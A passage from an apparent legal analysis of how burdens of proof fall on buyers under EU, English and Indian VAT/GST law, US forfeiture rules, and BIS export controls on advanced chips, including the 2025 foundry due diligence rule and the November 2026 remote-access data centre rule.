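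Stehcemp had collected an extract from the commercial register and certificates of Finnet's tax and statistical numbers. It had also received the diesel, paid for it and used it. The judges noted that a business can operate away from its registered office, and that a reseller who has goods delivered straight to the customer needs no warehouse. Under EU law, a supplier can count as a business without a licence or a tax return. The Polish authorities could therefore refuse the deduction only if they showed that Stehcemp knew or should have known of VAT fraud, and they could not require it to make checks that were not its responsibility. The Court left that question of fact to the Polish judges.

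The Court ruled on this again in January 2024, in *Global Ink Trade* (C-537/22), another Hungarian case. It accepted that an authority may rely on a buyer's lack of diligence, but repeated that the authority may not require the complex and far-reaching checks that its own inspectors can make. The main rule has therefore been stable for more than a decade. National judges still decide, case by case, what a buyer must do when there are warning signs.

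### When nobody can identify the real supplier

If the seller named on the invoice is a sham and the real seller is unknown, the buyer may have to prove that the real seller was in business. This is because EU law allows a deduction only for VAT on purchases from a "taxable person", broadly anyone who carries on an economic activity independently.

*Ferimet SL v Administración General del Estado* (2021) concerned scrap metal that Ferimet, a Spanish company, bought in 2008. The purchase fell under the reverse charge, where the buyer accounts for the VAT and the supplier never handles it. Ferimet drew up the invoice and named a supplier that, according to inspectors, had neither the staff nor the equipment to provide the metal. The inspectors accepted that the metal had arrived, but demanded about €140,000 in tax and a penalty of about the same size. Ferimet replied that the supplier's name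 was a formality, and that the state could not have lost any tax under the reverse charge.

The Court did not accept that the name was only a formality. Under the resulting rule, quoted in PwC's *ECJ*, the buyer must establish, on objective evidence, that the supplier was a taxable person, unless the authorities already have the information needed to check this. Authorities must look beyond the invoice and consider whatever else the buyer provides, according to VATupdate's *ECJ C-281/20 analyzed*. The supplier's status may also be obvious from the facts. The Court added that a buyer who deliberately puts a fictitious supplier on its own invoice may reveal that it knew of a fraud.

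A month later, in *Kemwater ProChemie*, the Court applied the rule to advertising at a golf tournament. DLA Piper reports that the supplier named in the documents denied any knowledge of the transaction. If the true supplier remained unidentified and nothing showed that it was a taxable person, the tax authority did not have to prove fraud or that the buyer should have known of it.

These rulings can be reconciled with *Stehcemp*, where the buyer also could not identify the real supplier, because the facts differ. Someone who delivers repeated loads of diesel is evidently in business, but a person who arranges a single advertisement may be a private individual or a business too small to charge VAT. The buyer's burden is therefore lighter for large commercial purchases than for small services bought from strangers.

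### The English test and the low price

In *Mobilx* (2010), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales had to define "should have known" so that tribunals could apply it. The judgment, published by The National Archives, covers three appeals over refused deductions in the mobile phone trade, two by traders and one by HMRC, the British tax authority. According to Maitland Chambers' summary, the judges held that "should have known" means the same as having "any means of knowing", the phrase in *Optigen*. A trader who had the means of knowing loses the deduction, but "not as a penalty for negligence", as quoted in Tax Disputes' *The Court of Appeal decision in Mobilx and others*.

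The court also held that HMRC must show that the trader should have known that the purchase was connected with fraud, not just that fraud was more likely than not. A tribunal can find this if fraud was the only reasonable explanation for the circumstances of the deal. HMRC has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. A tribunal must therefore find against the trader if it is 60 percent sure that no innocent explanation was reasonable, but must find for the trader if it is certain only that the trader should have seen a 60 percent risk of fraud.

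Lord Justice Moses, who gave the judgment, warned tribunals against concentrating too much on due diligence. A trader who asks all the proper questions still loses if it ignores the obvious answer. Many traders in carousels had thick files of company searches and trade references, but these helped them little if the deals made no commercial sense. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for two or three strangers offering the same quick, riskless profit on thousands of phones.

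British law has a separate rule for certain goods that fraudsters favour, including telephones and computer equipment. Under section 77A of the Value Added Tax Act 1994, HMRC can make a buyer jointly liable for VAT that someone else in the chain failed to pay, if the buyer knew or had reasonable grounds to suspect that the tax would go unpaid. The law presumes such grounds if the buyer paid less than the lowest price it could reasonably expect to pay on the open market, or less than an earlier buyer in the chain paid. The buyer can rebut the presumption by proving that the low price had nothing to do with unpaid VAT. In 2006 the Court of Justice allowed member states to use presumptions of this kind, as long as they are not excessively difficult to rebut.

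In July 2025, in a Czech case over motor fuel (*KONREO*, C-276/24), the Court of Justice held that a state may refuse a buyer's VAT deduction and also hold the buyer liable for the VAT its supplier failed to pay, if the buyer knew or should have known of the fraud. Such a buyer can pay the same VAT twice, once to the supplier and once to the state.

### India puts the burden on the buyer

India's goods and services tax (GST) also lets a business deduct the tax on its purchases. But section 16(2)(c) of the central GST law allows the deduction only if the tax has reached the government, whereas *Optigen* held that payment to the government was irrelevant. Section 155 places the burden of proof on whoever claims the deduction.

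The leading ruling on that burden concerns an older state tax with a similar clause. In *State of Karnataka v Ecom Gill Coffee Trading* (March 2023), a coffee dealer had claimed deductions on its purchases, but some of the sellers had lost their registration, paid no tax or denied making the sales. The dealer produced invoices and proof of payment by cheque. India's Supreme Court held that these were not enough and that the buyer had to prove "beyond doubt" that the transactions were real. It named the evidence it expected, including the seller's name and address, details of the delivery vehicle, payment of freight charges and an acknowledgement of delivery.

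That list could help an honest buyer know which records to keep, but it concerns only whether the goods really moved. A buyer with perfect delivery records may still lose under section 16(2)(c) if the supplier kept the tax, though courts disagree on this.

In *Suncraft Energy* (August 2023), the Calcutta High Court told the authorities to pursue the defaulting supplier before the buyer, except in cases such as collusion or where the supplier is missing or has no assets. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, noting the small sum involved. These exceptions remove most of the protection for buyers who dealt with front companies, which have nearly always disappeared by the time anyone looks for them. In 2024 the Kerala High Court upheld section 16(2)(c) as a valid condition.

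The Supreme Court was more favourable to buyers in *Shanti Kiran* (October 2025), a case on Delhi's former VAT. It let the buyers keep their deductions because the sellers had lost their registration only after the sales, and nobody doubted the invoices or the transactions. In January 2026 the Tripura High Court reached a similar result under GST itself, by reading section 16(2)(c) as not applying to genuine buyers acting in good faith. At that point the high courts were still split, and neither Supreme Court ruling had decided what the section means for such buyers. An Indian company should assume that it may have to pay the tax again, and many now withhold the tax part of the price until the supplier's payment appears in the government's online system.

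### Seized goods and the innocent owner

A seizure, unlike a tax dispute, takes away the buyer's servers. In American civil forfeiture, the government brings a case against the property rather than its owner, and the owner's innocence is irrelevant unless a statute makes it matter (Congressional Research Service, *Crime and Forfeiture*, 2015). Congress passed such a statute in 2000 as part of a general reform, whose main rules are in section 983 of the criminal code (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*).

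The government must first prove that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". If it claims that someone used the property in a crime, it must also show a substantial connection between the property and the crime. The owner can then keep the property by proving, to the same standard, that they are an "innocent owner".

What the owner must prove depends on when it acquired the goods. A person who owned them when the offence happened must show that they did not know of it, or that once they learned of it they did everything that could reasonably be expected to stop it. Prompt notice to the police or another enforcement agency counts in their favour. A person who bought the goods afterwards must show that they paid for them in good faith, did not know that the goods were subject to forfeiture and were "reasonably without cause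 to believe" it. Because carelessness can defeat a later buyer's claim but not an earlier owner's, a dispute over when title to a shipment passed could decide the case.

Section 983 excludes several laws that smuggling and illegal exports tend to break, so its innocent-owner defence does not apply to forfeitures under them. One is title 19, which contains the customs laws and provides for the forfeiture of goods brought into the United States, or sent out of it, contrary to law. Another is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions. A third is a 1917 law on the seizure of arms and "other articles" exported illegally.

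In *United States v. Davis* (2011), the government sued for forfeiture of a Camille Pissarro print under the customs laws. Sharyl Davis had bought it from a Texas gallery in 1985 for $8,500, and it later emerged that it had been stolen from a French museum in 1981. The government sued when she tried to sell it. Nobody suggested that she had known of the theft, but the trial judge ruled that the customs laws allow no innocent-owner defence, and the appeals court in New York agreed. Under the older burden of proof, which also applied, the government had only to show probable cause, a much lower standard than preponderance. Davis then had to prove that the print was not subject to forfeiture. An owner in her position can ask the authorities to return the property, but has no right to it.

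The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, is more favourable to owners. Goods that BIS officers seize under the Act must go back to the owner unless the owner is found to have committed a civil or criminal violation, so in effect the government must prove its case against the owner. But an owner would presumably lose the goods even for a violation without fault, such as shipping eight servers to another country without a licence. The government can also proceed under the customs laws instead, so buyers cannot count on this rule.

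### The burdens compared

| Regime | Who must prove what | Standard | What happened to the buyer's documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU VAT | The authority: the purchase was connected with VAT fraud, and the buyer knew or should have known | Objective evidence; national law sets the standard | In *Stehcemp*, a register extract and tax number, with real deliveries, meant that the supplier's "non-existence" was not enough to refuse the deduction |
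| EU VAT, real supplier unknown | The buyer: the supplier was a taxable person, unless the facts already show it | Objective evidence | In *Ferimet*, an invoice naming a sham supplier was not enough by itself |
| English VAT | HMRC: the buyer should have known, for example because fraud was the only reasonable explanation | Balance of probabilities | Since *Mobilx*, a file of checks does not save a trader who ignored the obvious |
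| Indian sales taxes | The buyer: the purchase was real and, on the strict reading of GST, the tax reached the state | "Beyond doubt" in *Ecom Gill* | Invoices and cheque payments failed; the court wanted delivery and freight records |
| US forfeiture with the innocent-owner defence | The government: the goods are forfeitable. The owner: its innocence | Preponderance for both | Later buyers need proof of payment and of having had no cause for suspicion |
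| US customs forfeiture | The government: probable cause. The owner: the goods are not forfeitable | Probable cause, then preponderance | In *Davis*, an honest purchase from a gallery failed |
| US General Prohibition Ten | BIS: the buyer knew of a violation | Preponderance in civil cases | A written warning can prove knowledge, as the lawyers' guidance did against AOS |
| US defence rule on counterfeits | The contractor: all three conditions for recovering its costs | No special standard | A missing approval or late notice is fatal, however careful the purchase |

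Buyers are best protected where the authority must prove what the buyer knew. The EU's sanctions on Russia excuse a company that had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach, while US rules on advanced chips sometimes presume against a company until it proves otherwise.

### The hosting company's tax and its servers

Suppose the reseller in the example was based in the hosting company's country, charged $4 million in VAT on the $20 million price and never paid it to the state. (If it had sold from another member state, the hosting company would have accounted for the VAT itself, so the reseller would have had no VAT to steal.) The real seller is unknown because the registration belonged to a firm that had closed. *Ferimet* should not be a serious obstacle, because somebody who delivers 64 servers for $20 million is plainly in business.

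The authority would then have to show that the company should have known of VAT fraud. Under *Mahagében* the company had no general duty to look up the closed firm in the public register, but its purchasing manager had questioned the low price. A judge could well treat the discount as a sign of fraud that called for enquiries, and the unanswered email as proof that nobody completed them. In England, HMRC would have to persuade a tribunal that fraud was the only reasonable explanation, and a 15 percent discount on its own probably falls short of that. HMRC might do better with section 77A, under which the company would have to explain the price if it was lower than the market could reasonably offer. If the company lost on both, it would be $8 million worse off.

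The company's obvious explanation for the discount would be that it thought the servers were smuggled, since smuggled goods sell cheaply for reasons unrelated to VAT. Under *Kittel*, a buyer loses the deduction if it should have known of VAT evasion, so a suspicion of smuggling alone might not cost the company its $4 million. But saying this would be close to a confession under General Prohibition Ten. The company's tax and export lawyers need to agree on one account of the purchase before either group writes to an authority.

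The manufacturer's message about the serial number matters less for tax than for export control. The *Kittel* test and the American test for someone who buys goods after an offence both depend on what the buyer should have known at the time of purchase, whereas General Prohibition Ten applies to each later use. The company could keep its $4 million deduction, prove itself an innocent owner and still need permission from BIS to switch the servers on.

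American officials would need help from the local authorities to seize servers in a European data centre. The risk of seizure rises if the company sends the failed server, worth about $312,500, to the United States for repair, or returns all 64. Notifying BIS of the return does not prevent a seizure on arrival, and the company's good faith would be no defence under the customs laws. Before shipping anything, the company should ask for a written assurance that the government will not seize the goods, though no agency has to give one.

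## The presumption against unvetted chip designers

Manufacturers can be deceived too, by customers that lie about what they are ordering or for whom. After one such case, BIS stopped relying on what most chip designers say about their own products. Since January 2025, it has presumed that a wide range of advanced chips are restricted unless a party it trusts vouches for them.

### Sophgo's order

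TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the world's largest foundry, which means it makes chips that other companies design. It stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US rules. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. The die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines, so TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

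John Moolenaar chairs the US House Select Committee on China. In a letter quoted in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), he calls Sophgo a front company and says Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies through it in 2023 and 2024.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. A penalty that size would be a record and, since the maximum is twice the value of the transactions, would imply about $500 million worth of dies. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to SMIC through South Korea. BIS called this its second-highest penalty ever, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). That review of the agency's main cases in early 2026 does not mention TSMC, and BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty against it.

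If BIS brings a case, TSMC's ignorance of Huawei's role may not be a complete defence. To fine TSMC for supplying Huawei, BIS would probably have to show knowledge, as it did with Bosch. But TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. If the dies exceeded the US performance limits, shipping them to China needed a licence, whoever Sophgo was working for.

### What a foundry cannot see

The main US limit depends on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are restricted, and so are some slower chips that pack their performance into a small area. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The designer knows its chip's TPP, but the foundry mostly has to rely on what the designer reports.

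In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat as a red flag any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. BIS (2025) explained why this was not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package it into something more powerful. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse its customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes how much trouble foundries had detecting false performance claims.

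BIS therefore based the new rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which a foundry or packaging firm can check for itself. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. People in the industry call it the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

### The presumption and the ways around it

The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or newer process, or with transistors that are not flat. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to export such a chip must presume that the chip exceeds the US limits and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres. The second presumption matters because certain licence exceptions may be open only to chips for other uses, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

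The presumption does not extend to finished computers. It does not affect the hosting company, for example, which bought complete servers.

| Who vouches | What they vouch for | Who qualified in January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An approved designer | The chip's performance is below the limits | Companies on a BIS list, which began with 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla |
| An authorised designer | The same | Companies based in Taiwan or a country on BIS's lists of close partners, with no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, that agree to supply information for reports to BIS |
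| The foundry | The packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Any foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries |
| An approved packaging firm | The same | Companies on a second BIS list, which began with 24 names, including ASE, Amkor and TSMC itself |

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

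The rule estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 90 million and a die measures 300 square millimetres, the estimate is 27 billion, which is below the limit. If a packaging firm puts two of these dies in one product, the total is 54 billion, which exceeds it. The rule therefore applies to the packaged chip and relies on whoever packaged it for the count.

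TSMC's place on the list of packaging firms is a little surprising, since its dies had turned up in a Huawei processor three months earlier. BIS evidently thought TSMC had been deceived, or at least that it could trust TSMC's measurements.

### Reports and the vetting form

A foundry that makes presumed or actual data-centre chips for an authorised designer must report to BIS every quarter. The report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and the product names, model numbers and quantities sold. Foundries need not report on approved designers, because the government has already vetted them. BIS put the duty on foundries because there are many designers but only a few foundries that can make such chips.

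Each report also includes a know-your-customer form, which BIS added to Part 743 of the EAR as Supplement No. 2. The form consists of yes-or-no questions, and every "yes" needs an explanation. They cover whether the designer lacks a website, has an invalid physical address, has a phone number with another country's code, or has made claims about its size that public records contradict. They also cover whether its managers overlap with a company on the US government's combined screening list, and whether any company in its corporate hierarchy is based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A "yes" without a satisfactory explanation is a red flag.

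These questions are sensible and would catch a careless front company, but they would do less against a company like Sophgo, which had a real business and real products. Its Chinese headquarters would have stood out among the answers, but that was already known. BIS expected the rule to add about 1,700 submissions a year, taking 385 hours in all. That is less than 14 minutes each, which is enough time to fill in a form but not to investigate anyone.

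### How the burden moved

Before the rule, if there were no red flags, a foundry could rely on a designer's statement that a chip was below the limits. If BIS disagreed, it had to show that the chip exceeded them. Now BIS only has to show how the foundry made the chip, and the foundry must show that one of the permitted people vouched for it. In EU VAT disputes, the burden of proof usually falls on the tax authority instead.

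The presumption is also harder to rebut than most, because only the listed routes count, whereas a company can normally use any convincing evidence. If the designer had no status and the packaging firm was not on the list, a laboratory test showing that a chip is slow would not be enough. The foundry would have to apply for a licence and submit the test with its application. In January 2025 BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year.

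The burden falls on honest designers that BIS does not know, and BIS meant the rule to keep their number small. It said that the countries whose companies could be authorised accounted for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. It also said that designers based in China could not join the list because they might come under "significant pressure" to give foundries false information.

### If the designer lied

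BIS wrote that meeting one of the conditions would allow a customer "to proceed without applying for a license". It did not promise that a foundry would escape liability if the information turned out to be false, so the rule is not a safe harbour in the strict sense. How much the rule protects a foundry probably depends on which information was false.

Suppose a foundry ships chips to an authorised designer in Taiwan. The datasheet gives a TPP of 1,000, but the true figure is 6,000, and the designer secretly sends the chips on to China. The wording of the November 2026 version of the rule ties the foundry's worldwide licence requirement to the designer's status, so the shipment to Taiwan needed no licence even if the chips were restricted. The false datasheet would therefore not by itself make the foundry liable. The result would be different if the foundry had knowledge that the chips were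 going to China.

If the datasheet was accurate but a Chinese company secretly owned the designer, the designer never met the definition of "authorised", however convincing its form. The foundry would have shipped restricted chips without a licence, and it would be liable even if it did not know. The fine could be up to $10 million, though a complete vetting file should reduce it.

An approved designer is safer for a foundry to rely on because its status comes from a government list, not from facts the foundry has to get right. BIS can remove a company from the list, but a foundry that checked the list on the day of shipment can prove the company's status that day.

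The transistor count protects a foundry against a lying designer in a different way, because the foundry does not have to rely on the designer's word. The foundry or packaging firm is then responsible for its own figures. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, so a small risk remains.

### What a place on the list is worth

With an approved-party list, BIS and other agencies examine a designer or packaging firm once, and its later orders can go ahead without a licence. This avoids the wait for an answer about each deal, which was the worst problem with BIS's 2004 clearance proposal.

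An applicant submits details of its ownership and records, and a committee of several agencies considers its compliance history, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent diversion. The committee may ask for an inspection. The company must report any important change, and BIS can suspend or revoke its approval. A designer risks little by applying, because a refusal does not trigger a new licence requirement.

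A company's place on the list does not cover its customers, though. Broadcom and MediaTek, both on the list, also design chips to other companies' orders. A foundry that relies on their status depends on them to know their own customers, and a well-funded front company might find it easier to hire an approved designer than to get approved itself.

BIS has also been slow. From 13 April 2026, a designer was supposed to have authorised status only for 180 days after applying for approval. Six days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December. BIS said that designers needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications. It estimated that the extension would lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

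The new date is less than four weeks away. As BIS described the scheme in 2025, the 180 days run from the application. A company that applied in early July 2026 and has had no answer would therefore lose its status at the end of the year, while one that waits until 31 December to apply would keep it until late June 2027. The extension notice is loosely worded and might allow everyone to count from 31 December, which would avoid penalising designers that applied promptly.

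### Was the rule still in force?

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule appeared a day after the AI Diffusion Rule and relied on it. The presumption determined how a chip was classified, but the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement made a licence necessary to send it to a designer outside China. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it became unclear what remained of the presumption. In Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association complained of "a fair amount of regulatory uncertainty". BIS had told some companies that they could still use licence exceptions from the Diffusion Rule, which it planned to rescind.

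Moolenaar raised the matter in his letter, which the committee published on 10 August 2026. He feared that foundries could read the announcement as permission to send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks, and could later cite the ambiguity as a defence. He acknowledged that many companies already behaved as if the rule applied. He suggested that BIS issue a clarification, like its guidance of 31 May on companies with headquarters in China, or formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packaging firms.

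BIS chose something very close to the second option in its November rule on remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the new designer-based requirement to section 744.23 of the EAR, the section Moolenaar had named.

### The narrower routes of November 2026

The November rule also closed the transistor-count routes to many designers. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), designers in three BIS country groups, or with an ultimate parent there, can now overcome the presumption only if they are approved or authorised. The groups are D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). A foundry may still need a licence for such a designer's chip even if it packages the chip itself and finds only 10 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory.

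China is the main target, but the presumption also affects Israel, which is in country group D:4. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot become authorised, because that status is open only to companies from Taiwan and country groups A:1 and A:5, which contain mostly US allies. Israeli designers of advanced chips therefore face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

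TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company is halting some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, and that TSMC's own technical checks no longer suffice. Chinese designers will mostly be limited to the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Samsung has also suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*.

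The industry's main objection is that the rule covers far more than AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* notes that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old and are used to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule would delay many designers worldwide and hurt start-ups in Asia. An industry insider told the Financial Times that licences for phone chips would probably be granted, but that waiting for them could delay production.

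The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. Its reason in 2025 was different: foundries could not verify what designers told them. A foundry that does its own packaging can largely solve that problem by counting the transistors, so the case for closing this route has to depend on who the designer is. That case is reasonable for China if the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can make at all. It is much weaker for Israel, unless BIS has evidence that Chinese companies are using Israeli designers as fronts.

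BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. In the meantime, an Israeli start-up with a new car chip can apply for approval or for a licence, but it does not get the 180 days of authorised status that a Taiwanese competitor gets while BIS considers its application.

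## Customer checks at data centres and cloud providers

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent access to them. For years US export rules did little to stop this, because they covered shipments of chips, and a customer in Shanghai can use a chip in a Malaysian data centre without it being shipped to China. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve customers in China. The November 2026 rule that narrowed the routes for chip designers is also meant to end this trade, and it relies heavily on suppliers and data centres to identify the customers.

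### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. The aim was to stop foreigners from using American cloud services for cyberattacks, according to Rapa and Evans (2024) in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. Each provider would have needed a written programme for collecting and verifying the identities of current and prospective customers, according to *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). Providers would also have had to report certain foreign customers that used their services to train powerful AI models.

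The proposal included an exemption that resembled a safe harbour. A provider could ask the Commerce Department to approve its programme for preventing abuse of its services, and an approved provider would not have had to follow the identification rules. This would have rewarded providers for watching what customers do, which is harder for a front company to fake than a name and address. But the exemption would not have promised immunity if a customer misused the service.

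Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. American data centres are also outside the new control of November 2026, which applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A company in Shanghai may therefore face fewer checks when renting chips in Texas than in Malaysia, although older rules on military uses still apply.

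In May 2025, on the same day that it issued its guidance on Huawei's chips, BIS warned that supplying advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider may require a licence. This applies if the supplier knows that the provider will train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that those models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS treats training models for such companies as a red flag for these uses. BIS could also put the foreign provider on the Entity List, even if it had broken no rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025).

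A separate document listed red flags for sellers of AI chips. One was a customer that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the main US controls on China began. Another was a data centre that could not confirm it had the power, cooling and space for servers drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 7,000 H100s. These signs would help a seller spot a warehouse passed off as a data centre, but they are less useful for detecting a hidden Chinese customer at a real one. Companies that did not update their policies risked a heavier penalty in a later case, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

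In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. The Federal Register notice covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for them, but now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. According to Pillsbury, these include that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount of the product sold to American users, and that the recipient's know-your-customer procedures must screen out unauthorised remote users.

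Meeting the KYC condition gets an application considered, but it does not guarantee a licence or protect the exporter if the recipient's procedures turn out to exist only on paper. The condition also relies on a buyer in China to turn away customers the US government objects to, such as those linked to the Chinese military, which American officials will find hard to check.

Guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents still applied. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), it covers subsidiaries wherever they operate, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot receive the chips without a licence. BIS (2026) added that "bona fide operators of data centers" that otherwise comply with the EAR need not stop using the chips.

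That sentence is the nearest BIS has come to a safe harbour for data centres, but it does not specify which checks make an operator bona fide. Less than six months later, BIS published a rule under which some operators could face restrictions if they continue to operate as before.

### What triggers a licence under the November rule

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, with knowledge that they are going to a data centre that gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The companies, called restricted companies below, are those that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or another country under a US arms embargo.

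The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. It has no exception for those run by US companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). No licence exceptions apply either. BIS will consider applications case by case, whereas most direct sales to restricted companies still face a presumption of denial, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence to rent Nvidia's newest chips abroad than to buy them.

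#### The arithmetic for 512 chips

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. If the hosting company's 512 chips are H100s, their combined TPP is about 8.1 million, well below the limit. A second lot of the same size would bring the total to about 16.2 million.

The limit is near 758 chips. At 15,824 per chip, 758 chips total 11,994,592, just below the limit. National Law Review uses 15,832 per chip, which puts the total 656 over the limit. The difference does not matter to a company that rents out whole eight-chip servers, because 94 servers are below the limit and 95 are above it on either figure.

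Newer hardware reaches the limit with fewer chips, taking 223 of Nvidia's B300s or four of its 72-chip racks. The limit is low by the standards of earlier US policy. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. 95 H100 servers draw only about one megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the level in the May 2025 guidance.

As worded, the rule's limit depends on how much computing power a customer can use at once, not on how long the customer can use it. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, but one that rents 700 for three years does not, even though it gets nearly 500 times as much computing. This is odd for a rule meant to stop restricted companies from training advanced models, since training depends on total computing as well as speed.

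#### Below the limit but still at risk

A data centre that stays under 12 million may still need a licence under the 2023 control, which covers chips exported "for" a restricted company. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS stated that this includes chips for a data centre where such a company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user.

Small data centres are the most likely to be affected. The table assumes H100s, and a single restricted company as the customer.

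| Chips the host has | Chips the customer rents | Aggregate TPP | New control (over 12 million) | 2023 control as BIS reads it (over half) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 200 | 3.2 million | No licence | No licence |
| 512 | 400 | 6.3 million | No licence | Licence |
| 1,024 at two linked sites | 1,024 | 16.2 million | Licence | Licence |
| 4,096 | 800 | 12.7 million | Licence | No licence |

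If the start-up renting 400 of the hosting company's chips is secretly Chinese, the company's main legal concern is the 2023 control, although the new rule has attracted more attention.

Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that in early November Nvidia told data centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia appears to have had the 50 percent test in mind, but an operator that follows only this instruction could still break the new rule. If it had 10,000 H100s and rented 4,900 to one Chinese company, it would be providing about 77.5 million TPP, more than six times the limit.

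#### Linked sites and several customers

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", even if their only connection is digital. This stops an operator from splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two buildings. But large cloud providers normally work this way, so many of them will have to treat several sites as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve restricted companies from the rest.

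It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to different restricted companies. Suppose three unrelated Chinese firms rent 300 H100s each. Each gets about 4.7 million TPP, and together they get 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) considers the point unresolved and advises operators to measure aggregate TPP across their whole customer base. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends tracking it for each customer group. Using the total is safer, since BIS describes the restricted customers in the plural and the rule is meant to limit what all of them can get.

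#### Customers of customers

BIS also applies the control to some customers that are not restricted companies at all. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble covers a customer that is training AI models for a restricted company, participating in the training, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (BIS writes SI, for "super intelligence", instead of AI because of a recent executive order, and D:5 is its list of arms-embargoed countries.)

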